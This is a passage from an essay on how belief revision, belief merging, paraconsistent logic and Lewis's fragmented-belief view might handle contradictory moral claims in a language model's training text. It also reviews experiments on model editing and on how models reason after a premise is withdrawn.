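Logicians avoid this by working with a belief base, the set of sentences a reasoner holds independently, and deriving all other beliefs from it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe's base says that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob's says that the party will support the subsidy, and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. The two bases have the same consequences, so Abe and Bob hold the same beliefs. When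 both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. By analogy, two models could give the same moral advice today and different advice after the same correction.

An operation called consolidation repairs an inconsistent base by removing its more dispensable sentences. Suppose the base consists of "if L then W", L and "not W", which can't all be true together. Any two of them are consistent, and the three possible pairs are the views of the strict moralist, the gentler author and the defender of white lies. Consolidation can adopt one pair or keep only what several pairs have in common, and it again requires a ranking to choose among them.

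Bases also bear on recovery, the most debated postulate in the field. Recovery requires that a reasoner who gives up p and then accepts it again regain all her original beliefs: K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. This seems right for someone who briefly doubts that she has a dollar in her pocket. But suppose you read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learn that the book is a novel and give up the belief that she had a child. If a reliable source later tells you that she did have a child, recovery requires you to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, even though your only evidence for that is the novel.

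This happens because contraction that satisfies recovery leaves conditionals behind. After you give up "she had a child", your belief set still contains "if she had a child, she had a son". A belief base that contained only "she had a son" and "she had a daughter" keeps no such conditionals. You lose both beliefs when you give up "she had a child", and you don't regain either when you later accept it again.

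Attempts to drop recovery while keeping belief sets also have problems. The most plausible one, severe withdrawal, implies that for any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, at least one can't be given up without losing the other. If a scholar can stop believing that her car is outside the house and still believe that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then she can't give up her belief about Shakespeare without also losing the one about her car. According to the encyclopedia, finding a satisfactory operation is an open problem.

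For belief sets, the dispute makes no difference to revision. When the strict moralist replaces W with "not W", the leftover conditionals all begin "if W", so "not W" makes them trivially true. The dispute does matter when someone withdraws a belief without replacing it.

### Why merging suits a corpus better than revision

The success postulate requires a reasoner to always accept the newest sentence because, as Konieczny explains in *Dynamics of Beliefs*, the theory assumes that new information is more reliable than what the reasoner already believes. That assumption doesn't hold for a training corpus, where a document's position is weak evidence of its reliability. If a reasoner revised its beliefs by the three authors' complete opinions in turn, it would end up with the last author's opinion, so its ethics would depend on the order of the documents.

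Konieczny notes that Delgrande, Dubois and Lang argue against this use of revision. They argue that if successive reports describe a world that isn't changing, there is no reason to prefer the latest. If some reports are more reliable, it is better to give them more weight explicitly and combine all the reports at once.

Some forms of revision can reject an input. In Makinson's "screened revision", for example, the reasoner holds a set of core beliefs immune from revision and accepts only inputs consistent with them. This would protect a moral outlook that a model already had, but it wouldn't help the model form one, since a network at the start of pretraining has no core beliefs.

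Merging treats the sources as equals. It takes a collection of belief bases, in which the same base can occur more than once, and a constraint that the result must satisfy, such as a law of physics. If the sources are consistent with one another and with the constraint, merging combines them. Otherwise, the result must still be consistent, provided the constraint is. A fairness postulate requires that when two sources that each satisfy the constraint are merged, a result compatible with one must be compatible with the other. Two more postulates together require that if two groups of sources reach compatible results separately, merging the groups must produce exactly those two results combined.

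### Merging three authors

Voting is a simpler way to combine sources, and it fails on the three authors.

| Author | If L then W | L | Not W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict moralist (L, W) | yes | yes | no |
| Gentler author (not L, not W) | yes | no | yes |
| Defender of white lies (L, not W) | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

The gentler author accepts the conditional because it is true whenever L is false. A majority vote on each sentence yields the inconsistent trio.

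Merging can compare whole views instead. One common method takes every combination of answers to L and W, counts how many of its answers differ from each author's, and picks the combination with the fewest differences in total.

| Possible view | From strict moralist | From gentler author | From defender of white lies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, W | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Not L, not W | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
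| L, not W | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Not L, W | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The result is "L and not W", which means that the comforting falsehood is a lie but isn't wrong. So contradictory sources can produce a consistent result.

But the defender of white lies wins only because we chose L and W as the basic sentences. Let E be the sentence that the falsehood is wrong if and only if it is lying. Answers to W and E fix the answer to L, so they describe the same four views. If we count differences on W and E instead of L and W, the gentler author's view has a total of 2, and the other two authors' views have 3 each. If we count differences on L and E, the strict moralist's view has a total of 2, and the other two have 3 each. Choosing L and W, though they may look like the natural pair, means judging which moral questions are basic.

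The result also depends on how the distances are combined. Suppose the sources are ten strict moralists and one gentler author. Summing the distances gives "L and W" a score of 2 and every other view at least 11, so the merged view is exactly the majority's. Another rule in Konieczny's survey minimises the largest distance to any single source. It rules out "L and W", which is 2 away from the gentler author, and selects the two views that are 1 away from every source. The merged opinion is then that the falsehood is either a lie or wrong but not both, which none of the eleven believes.

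A developer could also impose "if L then W" as a constraint when merging the views of the original three authors. That excludes the winning view and leaves the strict moralist and the gentler author tied at 3. The merged view would then be that the falsehood is wrong if and only if it is a lie, which leaves open whether it is one. Someone who chooses a merging rule is therefore making moral decisions, even if the rule contains no moral terms.

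### Does training do anything like this?

Pretraining doesn't minimise distance between whole views. Suppose the three authors write the same amount, and a model matches the frequencies in their text. Asked about each sentence in a separate conversation, with no clue to the author, the model gives each a probability of two thirds. If it always gives its more probable answer, it accepts all three and reproduces the majority's contradiction. Within one conversation, it infers the author from its earlier answers, so once it has accepted "if L then W" and L, it goes on to accept W, but it does this by following one author's view, not by merging all three.

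Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, argues for a closer connection between training and belief revision. The paper deals with small networks whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. If each input represents a basic sentence, each combination of inputs describes a state of the world. The network outputs 1 for the states it treats as possible, and its belief set is everything that is true in all of them.

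In one example, Aravanis trained a network to output 1 when at least two of its three inputs were 1. At first it output 1 for all eight combinations, so its belief set contained only logical truths. As training continued, it output 0 for one combination, then two, and finally the correct four. Its accuracy rose from 50 to 62.5, 75 and 100 per cent.

Aravanis proves that each such step is equivalent to one revision followed by one contraction. These operations satisfy the AGM postulates and further postulates by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, which govern repeated changes of belief. The proof requires that the network's output for any given input change at most once during training. According to Aravanis, this condition often holds in practice. It might not hold when the training text contradicts itself, because conflicting examples push the output in opposite directions.

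The theorem also establishes less about how training works than its title suggests. It shows that suitable revisions and contractions exist, but not that the network ranks its beliefs and gives up the least entrenched. Aravanis constructs the sentences for each operation from the network's states before and after the step, so the same construction would work for any process that passed through those states, including someone setting the outputs by hand.

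Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, doubt that training produces any such procedure. Model editing means changing a trained model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. The paper describes twelve unsolved problems with treating this as belief revision, several of which also arise for people. For example, if you learned that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, you wouldn't know whether to believe that both were American, both Canadian or both something else.

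Other problems are specific to language models. Pretraining text is fixed, and so are the human judgments used in much post-training, so neither stage requires a model to take in new information over time and adjust its other beliefs. There is little reason to expect a few more steps of the same training to make it do so. However, Hase and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved informative. They also ask whose beliefs an edit changes. If a model imitates many authors, training it on an isolated sentence such as "The Space Needle is in London" might change the beliefs of only some of the characters it can produce.

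"Fundamental Problems With Model Editing" tested edits on a network of 83 million parameters, trained on artificial text in which some facts make others more probable, as where a person studied affects what job they are likely to have. A Bayesian model of the same text supplied the beliefs that an ideal reasoner would have after each edit. The network learned the edited facts almost perfectly. But when an edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, the network gave the new answer only 1 per cent of the time. For example, after an edit changed which university a woman had attended, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the network didn't make that change. It also didn't come to accept the statement that the new fact "is true".

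The network was small, and Hase and colleagues tried only one editing method, so larger models or other methods might do better. The result is compatible with Aravanis's theorem but shows its limits. Aravanis derives a belief set from the network's whole pattern of outputs, and by definition that set includes all its logical consequences. In a language model, the answers about a person's university and her job are separate outputs, so changing one need not change the other.

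*VAL-Bench* suggests that disagreement in the corpus could set entrenchment, which would supply the missing ranking. A consistent system of beliefs would then form during pretraining, and since people's beliefs often underlie their values, developers might need fewer examples of good behaviour later. However, there is no way to measure contradiction inside a network. The simplest version, which would rank each sentence by the share of authors who accept it, also has a logical problem. Two of the three authors accept L and two accept "if L then W", but only one accepts both. An entrenchment ranking must place a conjunction level with its lowest-ranked part, whereas ranking by share would place this one lower. Gärdenfors also meant the ranking to reflect usefulness in inquiry, which is different from popularity.

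### What models do when a reason is withdrawn

A model could revise its answers well within a conversation even if it lacked a procedure for revising its parameters. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether ten open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters do this. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. It first reads that B has priority and chooses B. The user then withdraws that statement and asks again. The answer should stay the same in the half of cases where B also has the highest score, and change in the half where another candidate does.

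Every model chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, average accuracy was 93.1 per cent when the answer should change and 46.7 per cent when it should stay. Park and colleagues also adapted three existing tests, one about tracking events in short stories (bAbI) and two about logical inference (FOLIO and ProofWriter). The table gives accuracy in per cent, with and without a short explanation before the answer.

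| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay, direct | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, direct | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

In AGM terms, the user asks for a contraction, and the models remove too much. The belief base still contains B's score and the rule about scores, which together imply that B should be chosen. Many models seem to drop the conclusion when they lose one reason for it. Some written explanations suggest that the model excluded the candidate who lost priority and compared only the others. Results varied widely between models, however. On the candidate task, Llama 3.1 8B kept the right answer 91 per cent of the time, while Qwen3 14B did so 17 per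 cent of the time.

Step-by-step reasoning helped much more than instructions to be careful. When five models answered directly, an instruction to review the remaining evidence improved accuracy by an average of 3.2 points in cases where the answer should stay the same, and a general request for accuracy improved it by 1.4. Fine-tuning on examples of the candidate task had the largest effect. All five models then kept the right answer at least 98.8 per cent of the time, an average gain of 44.5 points. But this training raised accuracy on the other three tests by only 2 to 6 points in the same kind of case, so the models may have learned the regularities of one task and little about revision in general.

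If the same weakness affects values, a user could talk a model out of a sound moral judgment by refuting one of several arguments for it. Someone who learns that lying doesn't always destroy trust may still have other good reasons to think lying is wrong. But none of these tests involved moral questions, and stronger models may handle such cases better.

### Applying the theory to values

AGM grew partly out of attempts to describe changes in legal codes, so applying it to norms is plausible. The encyclopedia explains how to extend it to preferences too, by replacing ordinary sentences with ones of the form "p is at least as good as q". Researchers who tried such applications found that the theory needed modification. For instance, Governatori and Rotolo had to represent time explicitly in their model of legislation, because a law can apply to acts committed before it was passed.

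A larger difference is that the reliability of moral sources is much harder to check. When sources disagree about a date, an editor can check an archive and learn which source to trust on the next question. If many independent and mostly accurate witnesses agree on a date, their agreement is evidence. But a moralist's record is hard to check without relying on other moral views, and a majority of essays against white lies may show only that opponents of white lies write more essays. Choosing how much weight to give each source is therefore a large part of the moral question, though it seems like a technical detail when merging facts.

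Merging may also fail to settle on one set of values. Suppose three authors rank honesty, kindness and loyalty:

- honesty, kindness, loyalty
- kindness, loyalty, honesty
- loyalty, honesty, kindness

Two of the three authors put honesty above kindness, two put kindness above loyalty, and two put loyalty above honesty, so the majority's preferences run in a circle. We can avoid the circle by requiring the merged result to be a proper ranking and choosing the one with the fewest pairwise disagreements, added up across the three authors. Each author's own ranking has 4 disagreements, and the three remaining rankings have 5. This leaves a three-way tie that only some further preference can break.

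Revision and merging would remove neither duty in a dilemma like that of Sartre's student, because his duties to his country and his mother are consistent. But he can't act on both, so he must set one aside. The encyclopedia compares this to choosing which sentences to give up in a contraction, since both require priorities. But contraction removes a belief from the set, whereas the student can stay with his mother and still think he ought to have gone to fight.

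## Paraconsistent logic as a way to reason from contradictory text

Revision and merging deal with a contradiction by removing something. Since about 1910, some logicians have instead explored keeping the contradictory sentences and changing the rules for what follows from them. If this works, a reasoner could have inconsistent values on one question and still use the rest of its values to decide what to do.

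### Why one contradiction is a problem

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. This rule is called explosion, and William of Soissons found a short proof of it in the twelfth century. Let W again be the sentence that it is wrong to tell a dying patient a comforting falsehood, and let T be the sentence that the doctor should steal the patient's watch.

1. W (one author asserts this)
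2. not W (another author asserts this)
3. W or T (from 1, because an "or" sentence is true if either part is)
4. T (from 2 and 3, because 2 rules out W)

T could be any sentence, so the same steps also prove that the doctor should not steal the watch. If someone's values included everything that follows from them in classical logic, a single contradiction would imply that the person both should and should not take every action, so the values would be useless as a guide.

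People don't infer just anything from a contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* gives Alan Weir's example of a leader who believes war is always wrong, but whose country must go to war because people will otherwise die. It would be absurd for her to conclude that, since she is going to war anyway, she may as well bomb civilians. Scientists also work with inconsistent theories. In Bohr's theory of the atom, electrons orbit without radiating energy, but Maxwell's equations, which were part of the theory, require them to radiate. Physicists still didn't draw arbitrary conclusions about electrons.

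*Explosion and reasoning* argues that even if explosion is valid, it doesn't give someone with inconsistent beliefs a reason to believe arbitrary claims. On this view, a rule about what follows from what is not advice about what to believe. Someone who notices that she believes both W and "not W" has a reason to reconsider one of them, but no reason to steal a watch. This is plausible for people, who can choose which inferences to draw. A program that derives consequences mechanically has no such choice, so it needs rules that don't let it derive T from W and "not W".

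### Belnap's computer

A logic is paraconsistent if explosion fails in it. Deleting explosion from classical logic isn't enough, because steps 3 and 4 would still prove T, so logicians usually reject step 4, which they call disjunctive syllogism. When the sources both assert and deny W, "W or T" may hold only because W does, in which case denying W doesn't support T.

In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap described a computer that answers questions from a database with several sources. The sources make mistakes and disagree, and no general method can find every hidden inconsistency. The computer marks a sentence "true" when a source asserts it and "false" when a source denies it, and never erases a mark. A sentence then has one of four values: told true (marked only "true"), told false (marked only "false"), told both, or told neither. The marks on longer sentences depend on the marks on their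 parts.

| Sentence | Has a "true" mark when | Has a "false" mark when |
|---|---|---|
| not A | A has a "false" mark | A has a "true" mark |
| A and B | A and B both have a "true" mark | A or B has a "false" mark |
| A or B | A or B has a "true" mark | A and B both have a "false" mark |

A conclusion follows if it has a "true" mark whenever all the premises do. Suppose W has both marks and T has only a "false" mark. Then "W or T" and "not W" each have a "true" mark, but T doesn't, so step 4 fails. The computer answers "both" when asked about W and "false" when asked about T.

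If the computer reads the strict moralist, the gentler author and the defender of white lies, it gives both marks to L (the sentence that the falsehood is lying) and to W. It does the same if it reads ten strict moralists and one gentler author, because the marks, unlike next-word predictions, don't reflect how many sources made a claim. In a corpus with millions of authors, nearly every much-discussed moral sentence would have both marks, so the computer would avoid absurd conclusions but answer "both" to most moral questions.

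Belnap's scheme also assumes that each source calls a sentence either true or false, but some texts in a corpus present a claim as both. If one source reports that W is only true and another that it is both true and false, the computer needs a further value to record the combination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* explains that such a network of sources needs 16 values. The extra values make the record more detailed, but the same inferences remain valid.

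### Confining the contradiction about lying

In *The logic of paradox* (1979), Graham Priest set out LP, a logic with three truth values: true only, false only, and both. Its rules for "not", "and" and "or" are the same as in Belnap's table, without the value "neither". An inference is valid in LP if the conclusion is at least true (true only, or both) whenever all the premises are.

In classical logic, "if L then W", "L" and "not W" can't all be true. In LP, with the conditional read as "not L or W", three assignments of truth values to L and W make each of these sentences either true or both true and false.

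| Where the contradiction lies | L | W | not L or W | not W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In L | both | false only | both | true only |
| In W | true only | both | both | both |
| In L and W | both | both | both | both |

In the first row, the comforting falsehood both is and isn't a lie, but it is simply not wrong. In the second, it is simply a lie, and it is both wrong and not wrong. The three sentences imply a contradiction about L or W, but they don't determine which. T can be simply false in every row, so nothing follows about the watch.

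The first row shows that modus ponens fails in LP. L and "not L or W" are both at least true, but W is false only, so W doesn't follow from them. People use modus ponens whenever they apply a principle to a case, as in "lying is wrong, this is a lie, so this is wrong." *Free of Detachment* (Beall, 2013) discusses the objection that theoretical work depends on this inference. From these premises, LP allows only the weaker conclusion that either W is true or L is both true and false. *Logic of paradox*, an introduction on the website LessWrong, points out that explosion is a true sentence in LP, though nobody can use it as a rule. A language model could likewise state the principle of explosion correctly and never reason by it.

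Two common approaches recover some of the lost inferences. Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered, assume that sentences are consistent until there is evidence that they aren't. A strict moralist could infer W from L and "if L then W", and withdraw the conclusion if she found that L was also false. Relevant logics instead add a stronger conditional, not defined by "not" and "or", for which modus ponens is always valid. If the rule against lying has that form, L implies W. But in many of these logics "not W" also implies "not L", so L and W are each both true and false. The contradiction spreads further than it has to in LP, although it still doesn't reach T.

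### True contradictions and contained ones

Paraconsistent logicians disagree about what the value "both" means. Some, including Priest, accept dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. Their best-known example is the sentence "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it isn't and not true if it is. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) stresses that rejecting explosion doesn't commit anyone to dialetheism. One can treat "both" as a record of what people have asserted or have reason to believe, and still think every contradiction contains an error.

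For facts, this second reading is usually the right one. When Wikipedia gives two dates for the creation of the same title, nobody concludes that both are correct. The error doesn't have to come from carelessness. A conscientious writer can believe every claim in her book and also believe, from experience with long books, that at least one of them is false. Her beliefs are inconsistent but reasonable, and they give her no reason to believe absurdities.

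Laws are a better case for true contradictions. Priest imagines a country where one law denies the vote to everyone who isn't Caucasian and another grants it to all landowners. Phil isn't Caucasian and owns a small farm. If passing a law is all it takes to create or deny a legal right, Phil both has and lacks the right to vote until somebody amends the law. A judge may well do so, but the contradiction doesn't make unrelated crimes such as burglary legal in the meantime.

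Conflicting moral duties may look similar. In Helen Bohse's example, identical conjoined twins will both die unless surgeons separate them, and only one can survive the operation. The surgeons seem obliged to save the twin on the left. By the same reasoning about the twin on the right, they seem obliged not to. As in the case of Sartre's student, "we ought to do A" and "we ought to do not-A" don't contradict each other. Yet standard deontic logic, the classical logic of obligation, makes everything obligatory as soon as both are true:

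1. We ought to do A, and we ought to do not-A.
2. So we ought to do both A and not-A, because obligations add up.
3. "A and not-A" is classically equivalent to "A and not-A and B", for any B.
4. So we ought to do B.

One way out is to deny that a duty to do A and a duty to do B imply a duty to do both. Each duty then holds separately, and there is no duty to do the impossible. Another way out is to use a relevant logic, in which the equivalence in step 3 fails. That leaves a duty to do A and not-A, which leads to a contradiction if whatever is obligatory is permitted and impossible acts are never permitted. Deontic logicians who take this route can give up one of those two principles. They can also deny Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can", and accept that people in a dilemma will do wrong whatever they choose.

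None of these solutions needs a true contradiction. The simplest is to deny that two obligations add up to an obligation to do both, because the surgeons can then have both duties without any sentence being both true and false. For moral disagreement in a corpus, it is enough to treat "both" as a record of what authors have asserted, without deciding whether W and "not W" could both be correct. The stronger reading, on which both can be correct, may suit rules that exist only because someone enacted them, perhaps including a developer's written rules for a chatbot. On either reading, paraconsistent logic keeps the conflict from affecting the surgeons' other decisions but doesn't settle which twin to save.

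### A language model as one of the sources

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) built a version of Belnap's computer that uses a language model as a source. They asked the model in separate prompts whether it could verify each basic claim and whether it could refute that claim. They repeated each question, took the majority answer, and combined the two results into one of Belnap's four values.

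Allen and colleagues tested the method on 800 question-and-answer pairs from two collections of factual questions. Half the pairs had a wrong answer. The six models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best. When a model could both verify and refute an answer, or do neither, the method gave no verdict. On the remaining pairs, its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives true and false claims equal weight, was about 6 points higher than when models judged every pair true or false. But the method gave a verdict on only about 54 per cent of pairs and took roughly twice as much computation. They attribute the gain to abstaining on difficult cases, so it doesn't show that the models judged any given claim better.

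The models both verified and refuted about 30 per cent of the answers, but this figure may not measure the contradictions they absorbed from their training text. With one type of prompt, GPT models did this for 59 per cent of answers and Claude models for about 20 per cent, a large difference for models that presumably learned from much of the same public text. Video games had the highest rate, at 64 per cent, and history had the lowest, at 36 per cent, although historians disagree a great deal. Limited knowledge, or a tendency to go along with whichever question is asked, could explain these results as well as conflicting sources could.

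Allen and colleagues then used GPT-4o with a medication database of 228 statements, made up of 28 general rules and 200 facts about particular drugs. Some of the rules were deliberately false, such as one that benzodiazepines are not addictive. A reasoning program derived 712 further statements and asked GPT-4o about each. The program found 92 conflicts, including 25 over the conclusion that particular opioids are not addictive. It could still identify which conclusions were in dispute and draw others from the undisputed statements, whereas a classical reasoner could have derived any statement at all from the contradictions.

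These 92 conflicts are between the database and GPT-4o, not between two of GPT-4o's own judgments. They also stayed contained because of the logic that Allen and colleagues gave the program, which is related to Belnap's. GPT-4o only judged single claims, and the program stored each judgment so that it couldn't change during a proof. The experiment shows that an unreliable model can safely supply information to a paraconsistent reasoner, but not that a model itself reasons paraconsistently.

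### Does a contradiction in a prompt spread?

A more direct test is to put a contradiction in a prompt and see what the model infers. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open models a chain of five rules, "if X0 then X1" up to "if X4 then X5", with meaningless names in place of the symbols. The prompt stated that X0 is true and X2 is false, which contradicts the first two rules, and asked whether X5 is true. The expected answer was "Indeterminate".

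Seven models trained to answer directly gave the answer "Indeterminate" only once in 840 trials. They usually answered "True", as if the contradictory premise weren't there. Nine models trained to reason at length before answering did better, answering "Indeterminate" in 8 to 73 per cent of trials. The length of the rule chains doesn't explain the direct-answer models' errors, since all seven could follow a consistent chain of 128 rules without a mistake.

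But whether "True" is a mistake depends on which paraconsistent logic is used. In LP, neither X5 nor its negation follows from these premises, so "Indeterminate" is correct. With the stronger conditional of relevant logic, X5 does follow, and the contradiction affects only the earlier part of the chain. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their expected answer is a convention, and that the prompt included no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. The direct-answer models may have missed the contradiction or drawn a conclusion that some paraconsistent logicians would accept.

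Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) used a stricter convention in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*. If the premises contain a contradiction, the reasoner must stop and answer "False" to every question. GPT-4o did so for 56 per cent of 800 questions. Given "if A then B", A and "not B", it often noted the conflict but still concluded B. Bao and colleagues trained two smaller models to check the premises first, and both then followed the convention every time. A model's response to contradictions therefore depends partly on its training. However, a reasoner that stops altogether is almost as useless as one that accepts everything, because a single contradiction prevents it from drawing even unrelated conclusions.

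Some models detect contradictions when a prompt mentions the possibility. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory statements about the locations of fictional places and asked them to infer the relation between two places or point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o identified the inconsistency in 15 per cent of cases, and o4-mini, which reasons before answering, did so in 99 per cent. Models can also report contradictions that aren't there. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish claims that the premises leave open from premises that can't all be true, and found that they treat unresolved circular dependence as contradiction. For example, if A is true exactly when B is, A and B could both be true or both be false, which in Belnap's terms is closer to "neither" than to "both".

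None of these experiments tested for explosion, which would require asking about something unrelated to the contradiction. Islam and colleagues included unrelated rules in their prompts but never asked about them. Explosion seems unlikely in a model trained to predict the next word of human text, because people who contradict themselves about lying don't usually go on to infer that doctors should steal watches.

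A contradiction could spread in another way, though. Joshi and colleagues found that networks can use an author's accuracy on some questions to predict that author's accuracy on others. A passage that contradicts itself may suggest a careless author, and a model that continues the passage might then make more errors about unrelated things. To test this, researchers could give a model two passages about the dying patient, identical except that one contradicts itself, and then ask it about train times or the boiling point of water. If its accuracy fell only after the contradictory passage, the contradiction would have spread without the rule of explosion.

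## Fragmented belief, or one consistent view at a time

Paraconsistent logics stop a contradiction from spreading by weakening the rules of inference. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis instead thought that people with inconsistent beliefs could keep the ordinary rules, because they never reason from all their beliefs at once.

### Nassau Street

Lewis gave an example from his own life. He used to believe that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran east-west, that a nearby railroad ran north-south, and that the two were parallel. Even with the 20 degrees of leeway he allowed, the three beliefs couldn't all be true. Yet he didn't believe everything, as explosion would require, and he didn't believe the three sentences joined into one. He thought his beliefs formed overlapping fragments that guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the street's direction,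 another contained the railroad's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel.

Lewis applied the same idea to any corpus of information, such as an encyclopedia, a theory or a work of fiction. He wrote that an inconsistent corpus "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another". A sentence is true according to the corpus if it is true according to at least one fragment. Let A be "Nassau Street runs east–west" and B be "the railroad runs north–south". Each is true according to a fragment, but no fragment contains both, so "A and B" isn't true according to the corpus. Logics in which "A and B" doesn't follow from A and B are called non-adjunctive.

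This result counts against one way of reading Belnap's four values. In Belnap's table, "A and B" has a "true" mark whenever A and B both have one. Some logicians proposed to read the marks as truth and falsity according to a corpus, and to reject explosion on that basis. They needed a case in which "W and not W" is true according to the corpus but T, the sentence that the doctor should steal the watch, isn't. Lewis replied that a fragmented corpus might not provide such a case. If W belongs to one fragment and "not W" to another, "W and not W" belongs to neither, so the table's rule for "and" is wrong about such a corpus. Inferring T from W and "not W" as separate premises is still a mistake, because it mixes fragments.

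A reasoner can therefore use classical logic within a fragment, including modus ponens, which fails in Priest's LP. Lewis was inclined to think that fragmentation alone contains inconsistencies. He admitted that this would need a strenuous defence, but his argument against the four-valued reading requires only that fragmentation help contain them.

He found a different use for LP, as a logic for ambiguous sentences. "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank" is most plausible if "bank" changes its meaning halfway. Similarly, a strict moralist may call every deliberate falsehood a lie, while a more lenient author reserves the word for selfish ones. L, the sentence that the comforting falsehood is lying, is then true in one sense and false in the other. Some contradictions in a training corpus are probably of this kind. Fixing the meaning of "lying" would remove them, but it wouldn't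 settle whether the falsehood is wrong.

### What follows from some fragment and what follows from all

For the technical details, Lewis referred readers to older work. Stanisław Jaśkowski presented *A propositional calculus for inconsistent deductive systems* in 1948. According to Nicolás-Francisco, Jaśkowski wanted a logic that doesn't let a contradiction imply everything, is rich enough for practical inference, and has an intuitive justification. His justification, which Dunin-Kęplicz, Powała and Szałas quote in *Variations on Jaśkowski's discursive logic*, was that we sometimes combine the claims of several people in a discussion into one system.

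In this "discussive" logic, asserting A means asserting that A is possible, which here means true according to someone in the discussion. "Possibly A" and "possibly B" don't imply "possibly both", so the logic is non-adjunctive. Ordinary modus ponens also fails. Suppose the only participants are the gentler author and the defender of white lies. The gentler author accepts "if L then W" because he denies L, and the defender accepts L, but neither accepts W. Jaśkowski therefore added a stronger conditional, roughly "if anyone here is right to say L, then W", for which modus ponens is valid. Neither participant accepts this conditional, because one asserts L and both deny W.

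Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom used a similar construction in *The Logic of Inconsistency* (1980). They combined whole possible worlds and counted a sentence as true in the combination if it was true in at least one of them.

These approaches start from participants or worlds that are already separate. A logician can also divide an inconsistent collection of sentences mechanically, into its maximal consistent subsets. Each subset is consistent, but adding any other sentence from the collection would make it inconsistent. Adding "not T" (the doctor should not steal the watch) to the three sentences about lying gives a collection with three maximal consistent subsets.

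| Subset | What it implies about the missing sentence | Whose view it is |
|---|---|---|
| if L then W, L, not T | W | strict moralist |
| if L then W, not W, not T | not L | gentler author |
| L, not W, not T | L without W, so the conditional is false | defender of white lies |

If we accept whatever follows from some subset, we accept L and "not L", and W and "not W", though never T. If we accept only what follows from every subset, we keep "not T" and lose all three sentences about lying. We also keep "if W then L" (the falsehood is wrong only if it is a lie), which none of the original sentences states but all three views imply.

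Roos (2024), in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, uses a ranking of the sentences by reliability, if there is one, to rule out some subsets, and then accepts only what follows from all the subsets that remain. The procedure starts with the most reliable sentence and adds each next one if it is consistent with those already kept. If "not W" is the least reliable of the three sentences about lying, only the strict moralist's subset remains. Without a ranking, all three subsets remain.

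Lewis recognised both notions of truth according to a corpus, and each has a drawback. If a sentence has to be true in every fragment, "A and B" again follows from A and B, but a sentence that the corpus explicitly states may not count as true according to it. If truth in one fragment is enough, everything the corpus states counts as true, but we can't safely combine the sentences we accept. For a language model with fragments, the looser notion would cover whatever the model recommends in at least one context. The stricter notion would cover only what it recommends in every context, which is all a user can rely on without knowing which fragment is active.

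### Does the word "fragment" explain anything?

Egan argues in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021) that dividing Lewis's beliefs into fragments helps explain how he acts, while a single inconsistent set of beliefs would not. It is hard to say how anyone would walk through a town they believed to be geometrically impossible. In Egan's version of the story, when someone on Nassau Street asks Lewis which way is north, he points at right angles to the street, and when someone on the train asks him, he points along the tracks. Each response makes sense on a consistent map. Egan therefore compares belief to an atlas from which people select a map, an image he takes from the philosopher Seth Yalcin.

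Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, add that we need to know when someone uses which map. They imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but describes a fat, beardless man to a police artist. A second witness does the reverse. The description "believes that the culprit had a beard and that he didn't" fits both witnesses, though they would accuse different people. Elga and Rayo instead describe each witness with an "access table", which lists the information available to the witness in each type of situation. Similarly, "the model holds both values" is a poor description of a chatbot until we know which contexts bring out which value.

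In *Against fragmentation* (2014), Norby argues that fragments correspond to nothing in psychology. Whether someone recalls a belief depends on cues, and a cue can prompt one belief but not another from the same memory system. A picture of an octopus may bring back what a person believes about octopuses but not about spiders, although the same system stores both. If every such difference in recall marks a boundary between fragments, the boundaries do not match the divisions that psychologists have found.

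He also thinks the theory is trivial. Its central law would be that you are disposed to act on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But on this theory, a fragment is active exactly when you are disposed to act on the beliefs in it, so the law means only that you are disposed to act on a belief when you are disposed to act on it. If psychologists found out what triggers each belief, their findings would explain the behaviour without mentioning fragments.

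A weaker law, that people act on each of their beliefs in some circumstances, doesn't distinguish believing a claim from going along with it. Suppose a friend tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you talk as if it were so that the conversation can continue. You are acting in some circumstances on the claim that the tooth is gold, without believing it.

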